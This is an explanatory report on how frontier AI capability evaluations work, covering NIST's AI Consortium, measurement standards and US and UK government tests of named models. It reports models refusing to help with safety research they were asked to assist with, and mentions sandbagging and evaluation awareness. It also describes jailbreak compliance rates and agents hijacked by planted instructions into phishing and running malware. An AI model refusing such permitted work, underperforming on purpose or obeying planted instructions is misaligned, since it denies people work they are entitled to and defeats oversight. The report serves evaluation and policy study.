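# Standards for frontier AI capability evaluations: what a government-backed evaluation consortium can and cannot establish

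## What a capability evaluation is and who carries it out

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do under stated conditions, which may differ from what it usually does. For example, a model may be able to write working attack code and still refuse nearly every request for it. Most of the public argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and abilities that could cause serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers test their own models, often before release (a pre-deployment test), and government institutes and outside groups test them too. Laws rarely specify how to run these tests, and shared methods come mostly from voluntary bodies. One is the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations that works with the National Institute of Standards and Technology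 (NIST), the US government's measurement agency.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model could break into a small hospital's network without human help. The test and all its numbers are invented, but the steps follow published advice. Most of that advice comes from *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guide covers tests that software can grade. It leaves tests of AI agents, which act over many steps, to other documents, though many of its practices apply to those tests too.

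The team begins by writing down why it is testing and what it wants to measure, which the Network calls the measurement construct. "Breaking into a hospital" is too vague. A usable version might be "reaching the server that holds the patient records, starting from one ordinary staff account and with no hints from a person." This excludes stealing the staff account and avoiding detection. The Network asks evaluators to state such exclusions because they limit what anyone can conclude from the results.

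Task writers then build sixty simulated networks with different weaknesses. If all sixty depended on the same out-of-date program, the test would mostly measure knowledge of that program. The writers also keep the networks private, since a model trained on them would score better on them than on new ones.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, further training and repeated attempts. Engineers put the model inside a scaffold, the software that lets it type commands, read the results and keep notes. They rewrite the instructions, adjust the computing allowed per attempt, and decide whether to switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse. They have to do this on different tasks from those that produce the final score, or they will tailor the set-up to the scored tasks. The Network calls failing to keep the two sets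 separate "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". As a starting point, it suggests a few tasks for initial exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent held back for the final score. With sixty test networks, that could mean three for exploration, 42 for tuning and 15 held back.

The model now gets ten attempts at each of the fifteen held-back networks, 150 in all, because the same model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Scoring is easy because each records server holds a secret string, and a program checks whether the model has produced it. When answers are free-form, another language model often marks them, and people check a sample of its marks against their own. The model succeeds 64 times. Then somebody reads the transcripts and finds that on one network the model got the string without breaking in, because a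 task writer had left it in a shared folder. The team repairs that network and runs it again, and the model fails all ten times. That leaves 54 successes across nine networks.

The model's score is 36 per cent if the team counts successful attempts (54 of 150) and 60 per cent if it counts networks the model entered at least once (nine of fifteen). For a human baseline, the team hired professional penetration testers, who attack clients' systems with permission, and gave them a working day and a single try at each network. They got into eight of the fifteen, about 53 per cent. The developer has published a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that is supposed to trigger a safeguard or a decision. In this case, if the model gets into half the networks, the developer is not to release it without stronger protections.

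The model falls short of both the threshold and the humans when judged by its success rate per attempt, but passes both when judged by whether any of its ten attempts succeeds, although the humans had only one try. Either count can be appropriate, depending on the attacker. An attacker who can retry without consequence cares whether any of ten attempts works, while one whose first failure sets off an alarm cares about the rate per attempt. The Network advises choosing the count that fits the construct and documenting the choice. A good report here would give both figures, along with the settings, the repair to the network and the small sample size of fifteen.

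### From a score to a harm

This test uses fifteen simulated networks, but it is meant to help assess the risk that a criminal will shut down a real hospital. Inferring that risk from the score takes several steps, each resting on its own assumption. Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so the same result can be valid for a modest conclusion but not for a stronger one.

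The modest conclusion is that the model has the ability the team defined. This assumes that the tasks represent that ability, that the model used it to solve them, and that the set-up gave it a fair chance. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains that scores can be too high or too low. They can be inflated because any task precise enough to become a benchmark is also precise enough to train for. A low score may reflect an incidental failure, such as a dropped connection in the test software, that has little to do with hacking.

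To infer what a real user could do with the model from the model's ability, one has to assume that the test resembles the world in the ways that matter, which researchers call external validity. The hospital may have an alert technician, and the attacker may have a worse or better scaffold than the test team had. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a recurring problem called the deployment bottleneck, a single specific weakness that keeps a system from being much use in practice even while its benchmark scores climb. Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, which is known as evaluation awareness. The user's own skill matters too, so some researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. The Network's guide does not cover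 uplift studies. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance.

For harm to be likely, someone must also want to attack the hospital, nothing else must stop them, and the damage must be hard to undo. A hospital with good offline backups suffers far less from the same break-in. If the worry is that a model will act on its own, evaluators also need to know its propensity, the tendency to use an ability harmfully. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that proof that a model can do something is little evidence of when it would try. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that attendees at a meeting of Network members noted that evaluations do not always measure risk.

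A success is also stronger evidence than a failure. If the model reached the records server by a genuine route, it can do so, at least in that set-up, even if later attempts fail. If it never got there, the team has learned only that this model did not manage it with these instructions, tools and budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It also cites an observation by Apollo Research, an evaluation group, that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed once someone sets them up better. Fixed computing budgets can likewise understate a system's capability, or even change which of two systems performs better, according to *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026). A model may also fail because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming.

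For these reasons, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) concludes that policymakers should leave a safety margin above the measured result. Treating the result as a lower bound seems right for the tasks the model really solved. It is less safe for the broader ability those tasks are meant to measure, because leaked answers and shortcuts raise scores and can put the supposed lower bound above the model's actual ability.

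A team's failure to elicit a capability from a model is informative only if the team tried hard enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a sensible target, the performance that a motivated bad actor could plausibly reach by improving the model after training. But there is always some further way to improve performance, and the paper leaves open how much effort is enough.

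*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises an argument by Righetti that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous. The claim about passing is right, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be no help to a non-expert who wants to build a weapon. The claim about failing holds only where the tasks were easier than the harmful act and the team tried hard to get the model through them. Failure is decent evidence that the ability is missing after weeks of skilled elicitation, but close to none after an afternoon of prompting. A poor test leaves open whether the model has the ability, so it matters who has to settle the question. Miotti and Wasil, in the same summary, want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. Evaluations alone cannot yet provide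 that, and the UK institute has stated that they cannot certify that a system is safe.

### Four things called a standard

People who call for "standards" in AI testing can mean different things. One is a measurement procedure, which describes how to run a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a draft of this kind from January 2026. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that automated benchmark evaluations cannot meet every evaluation objective.

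A reporting format lists what evaluators should disclose after an evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for the chemical and biological tests that developers describe in their model reports. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much openness as possible, partly to make results reproducible, meaning that another team running the same test on the same model gets the same result. The Canadian institute makes an exception for details such as weapons-related datasets, according to a UK AISI summary.

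A third kind of standard requires testers to be competent and independent of the company whose model they judge. Promises to meet this standard can be weak. US technology executives signed a joint commitment in September 2026 that included work with external auditors, but according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026), companies could apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

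The last of these is a threshold, such as a rule against releasing a model that succeeds on half the networks. It requires a number, someone with the authority to apply it, and a consequence when the number is reached.

Agreeing on how to measure a capability does not set a threshold for it, just as agreeing on how to measure blood alcohol does not set a drink-driving limit. Utah's limit is 0.05 per cent and Nevada's is 0.08, and neither state could learn from better breath-testing equipment that its limit is wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between risk analysis and risk evaluation. Risk analysis gathers information about how likely and how severe a harm is. Risk evaluation, a confusing term in a report on capability evaluations, compares the results with criteria set beforehand to decide whether the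 risk is acceptable. The Network limits its guide to measurement and excludes the interpretation of results.

Interests probably also matter. A developer and its harshest critic can agree that tuning data and final test data should be separate, because the rule burdens neither of them much. A threshold may be harder to agree on because it can stop a product. But a threshold is also weak without an agreed procedure, because the developer in the invented test could release its model by reporting the 36 per cent result and omitting the 60 per cent one.

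### The people who do the testing

Evaluation teams have no fixed make-up, and in a small group one person may do several jobs. Subject experts, here people who know hospital systems and how criminals attack them, decide which ability matters and whether the tasks resemble it. Task writers turn that judgement into tasks a computer can run and score. They also cause many of the bugs, like the string in the shared folder. Elicitation engineers build the scaffold and tune the set-up, and their work determines how much evaluators can conclude when a model fails.

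Statisticians decide how many tasks and attempts the team needs and how much uncertainty to report. Their methods are still developing. NIST tested one family of statistical models on results from 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases it gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. Security staff isolate the test so that the model cannot reach outside systems or look up the answers, and they guard any hazardous material. All of these staff may be short of time, because dangerous-capability tests often take place "under intense time pressure", which *STREAM (ChemBio)* links to commercial release schedules. Haste makes errors more likely.

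The developer is usually the first to test a model and has the fullest access to it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a typical two-stage process in which internal teams assess the model's capabilities and then the protections around it. At a workshop that Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes in *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

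Government institutes do not sell the models they evaluate, and they can draw on expertise elsewhere in the state. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the centre that does this work in the United States. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations that focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it is not neutral in every respect. Cooperation with developers can take the form of a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract that members of the NIST AI Consortium sign.

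A third-party evaluator is neither the developer nor part of the government. Most test a finished model for a limited time, but an embedded evaluator has continuing access inside the company. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors bring methodological independence and extra expertise "in appropriate contexts". But unless the law requires the developer to allow it, an outsider needs the developer's consent to see an unreleased model or switch off its safeguards.

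The names of the public bodies have changed several times. In July 2023, seven US companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included testing their systems before release. Britain and the United States each created an AI Safety Institute around the AI Safety Summit that November, and leaders meeting in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to link such institutes, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 and has since taken a longer name. The British body became the AI Security Institute in 2025. In June of that year, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". NIST's consortium dropped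 "safety" from its own name in May 2026 to reflect its "newly expanded goals" (quoted in The National, 2026). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use outside statutes, and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. An "SI system" in a NIST document is therefore any AI system, not the hypothetical machine beyond human ability that researchers usually mean by superintelligence. In early December, Giella still found both terms in use on the websites of the State and Energy Departments.

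## The NIST AI Consortium and how its members write measurement standards

The NIST AI Consortium is made up of companies, universities, non-profits and a few public bodies, and it has no authority over its members' models. NIST announced it as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) on 2 November 2023 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, three days after President Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. NIST's founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), lists nine tasks. One was to develop guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, "with a focus on capabilities that could potentially cause harm". Others included building test environments, improving red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and authenticating digital content.

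More than 600 organisations sent letters of interest within the 75-day window, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* page, and by 8 February 2024 the group had over 200 members. It later passed 280, and members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. Little public news followed. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to convene the Consortium to develop a measurement science for AI, and on 29 May 2026 NIST (2026) gave it its present name and a wider scope. The new aims include AI adoption and promoting the use of American AI. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that the Consortium had not been very active.

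The group kept the name NIST AI Consortium after the switch to "super intelligence" in autumn 2026. NIST's joining page, updated on 20 October, still uses that name but now describes the work as a measurement science for super intelligence. The membership may have shrunk. NIST (2026) counted more than 290 organisations in March, but the NIST member list of 20 October has about 190 entries. However, existing members had to sign an amendment to their contracts, and some may be missing from the list because they have not yet signed.

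### What members sign and what they may say

Any organisation that is a legal entity, including a foreign one, can apply if it has expertise, products, data or models to offer, but individuals cannot. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, explain that NIST screens every applicant before inviting it to sign the membership contract (CRADA). There is no deadline, and NIST takes qualified applicants in the order they apply.

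NIST makes the contract template available to qualifying applicants, and the terms it has described publicly are mostly administrative. A member must name every person who contributes, even informally or briefly. It must work with NIST staff and the other participants, and NIST expects it to supply things such as technical expertise, models, data or meeting space. None of these terms requires a member to submit a model for testing, follow a guideline or disclose a result, and a company that doesn't join faces no penalty.

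The strictest published term concerns publicity. The amended contract gives members one approved statement, which describes them as collaborating with NIST to establish a new measurement science. The statement must include a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the Consortium or endorse any product or service used in it. Members may repost NIST's announcements, but NIST warns of "appropriate action" if they go beyond the approved wording. It also asks them to submit opinion articles for review and clearance before publication.

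NIST was more relaxed about members promoting themselves in 2024. Its *AISIC Member Perspectives* page collected members' comments for the launch, and quite a few of them read like advertising. Backpack Healthcare called itself the only paediatric mental health company in the Consortium, "poised to leverage its expertise in advanced AI solutions". An agency that had tested none of these products would understandably want to stop such promotion.

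Membership therefore shows that an organisation passed NIST's screening, signed a contract and offered something NIST could use. It is not evidence that a member's model is safe, or that anyone at NIST has looked at it. The October list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as the New York Public Library, the tractor maker Deere and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids.

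NIST gets access to frontier models for testing through agreements separate from the Consortium's. Its March 2026 slides divide the agreements of CAISI, as the testing centre was then called, into two categories. Under memoranda of understanding with frontier labs and others, the centre gets privileged access to models before and after release and can share results confidentially. The Consortium's CRADA is in the second category, with agreements that provide private benchmarks and proprietary data. A developer can belong to the Consortium without having a testing agreement, so finding out whether the government has tested a model requires asking about that agreement.

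### The six task groups

NIST described the new task groups in its May announcement. The Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft group works on a draft standard for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. The AI Documentation Cards group prepares templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests. The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods group collects gaps and open questions in evaluation science from different kinds of organisations and ranks them by priority. The Annotation for AI Risks and Validity group supports a tool kit for ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing AI risks and impacts.

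The BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. NIST is also restarting the old Consortium's Chemical and Biological Security group to share measurement and evaluation methods relevant to those fields.

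Of the six groups, only the chemical and biological one focuses on the kind of severe harm that dominates the debate about frontier models, and none focuses on hacking. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a commercial summary of the May notice, lists cybersecurity among the Consortium's focus areas, so NIST may add a group for it later. The omission may also reflect a division of labour, since CAISI leads a separate task force of federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, that works on national security tests. Details of a model's hacking ability are easier to discuss there than among 190 organisations.

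### A zero draft's route to a standard

*The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of NIST slides, distinguishes standards from the voluntary guidelines that agencies like NIST produce, although people loosely call many NIST documents standards. A standard is a document that a recognised body has approved after its participants reached consensus. In the United States, private organisations lead this work, which can take a long time. To give them a head start, NIST writes a "zero draft", a draft standard that is as thorough as it can make it, and hands it over as a proposal.

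NIST announced the zero drafts project in March 2025 and asked the public which topics to choose. It picked two, including TEVV, the subject of the first task group, and published a detailed outline of the TEVV document for comment that July. The remaining steps are a full draft, more rounds of comment and revision, and submission to a standards body. At the end of July 2026 the TEVV document was still an outline. The other draft, on public documentation for AI models and datasets, was further along. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is its first full text. NIST took comments on it until 16 September and said that the next revision might be the last.

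The Consortium's members contribute to this process, but they have less control over it than the phrase "writing standards" implies. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists the Consortium as one of four sources of input, along with emails, listening sessions run by outside groups and a working group on AI standards coordination. Members of the task group presumably get more of NIST's attention than outsiders who send emails, but outsiders can make the same points, and NIST describes the finished drafts as its own proposals.

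A standards body may decline the proposal. If it accepts, its participants can rewrite the text, and NIST expects that they probably will. The result is a voluntary consensus standard, so no one has to comply unless something else requires it, such as a law, a regulator's rule or a purchase contract.

This has happened with other technical standards. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs Axiomatic AI, gives the example of cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. NIST has run a validation programme for them since 1995 under a federal standard, FIPS 140. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Taylor credits that programme with building the market for trustworthy modules. He wants federal agencies to use their purchasing power in the same way for AI, by requiring test evidence with each system they buy.

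The TEVV draft may be too general for that purpose. NIST plans a framework of concepts, requirements and objectives in which each organisation defines its own requirements, and says the draft will not focus on specific methods. A developer could probably follow such a standard and still choose its own hacking tasks, number of attempts and pass mark.

### A thin public record

In its 2023 notice, NIST promised that the Consortium's work would be "open and transparent". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the Consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that it had been unclear what the group was doing. NIST's main pages on the Consortium support this, since they cover members, rules and aims but list no finished publications. The October version of the joining page keeps the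 rest of the old sentence, about a "hub for interested parties", but drops the words "open and transparent". Members receive the complete list of activities, with goals and outcomes.

NIST's AI centre and other parts of the agency have published a good deal since 2024, but it is hard to tell from outside how much Consortium members contributed. The AI Safety Institute released a second draft of its advice on preventing misuse of powerful models, which NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page lists with a comment deadline of March 2025. In January 2026 CAISI issued its draft on automated benchmarks (AI 800-2). By late March NIST had added reports on statistical models (AI 800-3) and on monitoring AI systems after release (AI 800-4). The documentation zero draft and a new testing platform followed in July, and a framework for designing evaluations in August. The centre, now CAISSI, is taking comments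 on a draft about uplift studies.

Taylor remembers the early Consortium as a success. Taylor says members formed an active community around child safety, biodefence and the provenance of synthetic material, and that the resulting norms spread through the participating companies and then across the industry. This is plausible, since engineers can learn a lot from one another without publishing anything. But Taylor helped build the Consortium, and the article names no document, company or changed practice that a reader could check.

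The complaint about the public record seems right. The complaint about output is harder to judge, partly because NIST's rules now allow the people best placed to say whether the meetings are useful to make only one approved statement about them. Publishing minutes and a list of which members worked on which draft would settle much of this and take little effort. NIST could still withhold the chemical and biological material.

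### NIST's current advice on testing

AI 800-2 is the document most relevant to an ordinary capability test, and it already has influence outside the United States. The international Network's own guide (NAAIMES, 2026) refers readers to AI 800-2 for more detail on testing agents. People outside the Consortium could also help shape the draft, because NIST took public comments until 31 March 2026. Civil rights groups praised its attention to validity and reproducibility in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and asked NIST to expand it. The Alliance is also a Consortium member.

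Researchers at Princeton University had a more technical objection. The draft concentrates on what a model can do, and they argued that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" as an objective and that NIST should treat reliability as a separate one. This seems clearly correct for a company choosing a model to process insurance claims, because a system that works on average but fails unpredictably is a poor purchase. Reliability matters less in tests for dangerous abilities when an attacker could retry freely.

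AI 800-3 addresses a different weakness of benchmark scores by distinguishing benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the success rate on the particular questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is the expected success rate on the wider set of similar questions the test is meant to represent. The two can differ widely. Suppose that in the invented hospital test the model succeeded six times out of ten on each of nine networks and never on the other six. The 95 per cent margin of error around its 36 per cent score is then about 6 percentage points for those fifteen networks, but about 17 points for networks of that kind in general. The wider margin gives a range of 19 to 53 per cent, which includes the developer's 50 per cent threshold. Running the model a thousand more times on the same networks would shrink the first margin but barely change the second, so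 the team would need to test more networks.

NIST's proposed tool is the generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, each AI system has an ability *a*, each question has a difficulty *d*, and the chance *p* of a correct answer follows from the difference between them:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

In the statistical model, question difficulties vary randomly around an average, as if the questions were drawn from a larger pool. Fitting it to real results gives an estimate of each question's difficulty and shows how much of the variation in scores comes from the questions. This can help evaluators find odd items, such as a supposedly hard question that every AI model gets right, but it can't show whether the pool was the right one. If the simulated networks are nothing like a real hospital's, better statistics will produce a precise estimate that still doesn't measure performance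 on real hospital networks.

On 27 July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testing platform that addresses contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the test questions in training. Developers volunteer their models, and the platform tests them all on hidden data in a closed environment, using the same metrics. Anyone who accepts the participation agreement can take part. Developers receive a score, which Consortium membership does not provide, and learn how their systems compare with others on the same data.

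NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists three initial tasks, all of them image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the scores have little to do with catastrophic risk so far. NIST plans to add more tasks. Hidden data and common scoring would be just as useful in a test of hacking or biological knowledge, but a developer that expects an embarrassing result can stay away from a voluntary scheme.

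NIST published a draft of its newest framework, the TEVV-Athlon, in August 2026. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standards work in the United States, describes it in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) as a four-stage method that organisations use to build assessments around their own objectives. This should suit a hospital or a bank that wants to know whether a product works for its own staff. But because the framework doesn't set a common test, two developers could both follow it properly and get scores that can't be compared.

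### Away from safety, or back to measurement

Critics of the 2026 changes see a retreat from safety, and FedScoop described the new scope as part of a continuing trend away from it. The changes in wording support them. In 2023, the Consortium's metrics were supposed to promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", particularly the most advanced systems. By May 2026 the aim was "the development and use of AI", and by October it was "the development of super intelligence (SI)". NIST has also removed safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods from the list of expertise it wants from members, and added security vulnerabilities.

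The opposing view is that NIST is a measurement agency and has returned to that work. Every rewrite has kept the phrase "proven, scalable, and interoperable" to describe the techniques and metrics sought. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took a similar view in 2025, when "safety" was removed from the AI Safety Institute's name. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie called the change a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". This view has some merit, since sound methods are as useful in a bioweapons test as in a test of a customer-service chatbot, and companies may cooperate more readily with an agency that lets others decide what risk is acceptable.

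But encouraging adoption and promoting American products go beyond measurement and give the Consortium a stake in how AI systems are perceived, which is awkward for a body that develops the methods for judging them. Even if those methods are neutral, the choice of which abilities to measure may not be. The task groups weaken the critics' case, however. NIST has brought back the one on chemical and biological security, and BENGAL studies misinformation even though the AI Action Plan calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework.

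Taylor's account suggests that a lack of funding and access constrained NIST more than the Consortium's name did. Taylor writes that NIST needed evaluation teams working inside and alongside the frontier labs, and that its small team lacked the funding and access to do this even when the Consortium had "safety" in its name.

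## US and UK government tests of named models

The US government's access to unreleased models depends on agreements with individual companies. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased.

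The Trump administration kept the two older agreements but renegotiated them to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the agreements "ongoing". Meta belongs to the Consortium but was not among the five companies.

### What the agreements give and require

CAISI gets access to the models before and after release, and frequently gets versions with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

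The public descriptions include no government right to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) or its training data. In 2026, CAISI was still accessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, much as a paying customer does, although the developers had switched off some safeguards for it.

The British arrangements are similar. UK AISI describes memoranda between the UK government and Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with the institute. Its research partnership with Google DeepMind also includes shared data and joint publications. Microsoft has agreements with both governments and says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that government expertise will help it anticipate national security risks.

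Little of the American work reaches the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. NIST's list of CAISI updates has several entries on Chinese models but only one pre-deployment test of an American model, from 2024. The American public mostly learns how American models performed from CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models, which include American ones for comparison. UK AISI publishes more, including its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pools two years of results.

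No published term requires a company to act on a finding. In its announcement, CAISI refers to "voluntary product improvements", and companies do make some. OpenAI said its work with NIST gave it insights into two new vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. But a company has its own reasons to fix security holes. Delaying a launch because of a finding would cost it much more, and the agreements contain no known mechanism for requiring a delay.

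The government also has powers beyond testing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access for everyone. Axios suggested that American developers might now hesitate to show off their most capable models because they fear further intervention. That would be a serious problem for voluntary testing, since a company that expects a bad result to lead to a ban has less reason to hand over a model with its safeguards off. Developers can also decline the White House's request, made that month, for 30 days of early access.

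### Tests of American models, from o1 to GPT-5.5

The US and UK institutes published their first joint tests in late 2024. The tests covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, according to UK AISI's list of publications. The institutes tested biology, hacking and software development, and treated their findings as preliminary because they had little time. OpenAI had released o1 about two weeks before the report came out, so customers could not use the results before the launch, although the company could.

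Both models are now mainly of historical interest. CAISI starts its current trend lines with o1, which came out when leading models began to reason at length before answering.

In spring 2026 UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 narrow hacking tasks at four difficulty levels and on simulated multi-step attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was among the strongest models the institute had tested and the second to complete one of the simulations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already scored well above earlier models, so the institute could conclude that the recent gains were not confined to one company, which OpenAI could not have established by testing only its own model.

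The British institute also studies propensity. It tested whether four Anthropic models, including a preview version of Opus 4.5, would deliberately sabotage safety research they had been asked to help with. The researchers confirmed no case of sabotage, according to a summary by Nexairi Mentis, though the preview model and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help. This is modest reassurance about the situations tested, made stronger by the fact that the models could not reliably tell those situations from real use.

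### DeepSeek and the choice of opponent

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so a government institute can download and test these models without needing the developers' permission or owing them confidentiality. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of China's frontier models.

CAISI published the first large test on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The performance gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the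 report made clear that "American AI dominates".

There is good evidence that the best American model was ahead. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of the model Kimi K2 Thinking includes a table covering eight of the benchmarks, and GPT-5 beats DeepSeek V3.1 on all of them. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scores 73.5 per cent and V3.1 scores 40 per cent.

Lutnick's summary describes the frontier fairly, but it is misleading as advice to a company that wanted to run a model on its own servers. That company could not have chosen GPT-5 or Opus 4, so the relevant comparison was with gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the group. V3.1 beats gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks and loses only on the two that test hacking. It also beats Opus 4 on three of the eight, including a mathematics test where it scores 77.6 per cent to Opus 4's 66.7.

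For its cost comparison, CAISI used another American model, which it reported cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of the model that led on performance. The choice is reasonable, because a system's price matters little to someone who could get the same results from a cheaper one. But the result concerns a single model, so it supports a narrower claim than the heading about "comparable U.S. models". The cost and performance findings also concern different models, so together they do not show that any one American model is both far better than DeepSeek and 35 per cent cheaper.

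The gap was wider in the security tests. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. The American models complied with 8 per cent. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

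Ticong (2025) explains in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights, not the company's online service. This is the right test for a business that installs the model itself. It is less informative about DeepSeek's app, where the company can add its own filters.

The evaluation also measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. This is worth measuring, but it differs in kind from hacking skill, and the results depend heavily on how the questions are asked. In CAISI's later test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points when tested in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

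### Eight months behind on which tasks?

CAISI had become more transparent about its method by the time it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures suggested the model was about two months behind, level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The published scores account for much of the disagreement.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
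|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimate from a subset) |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
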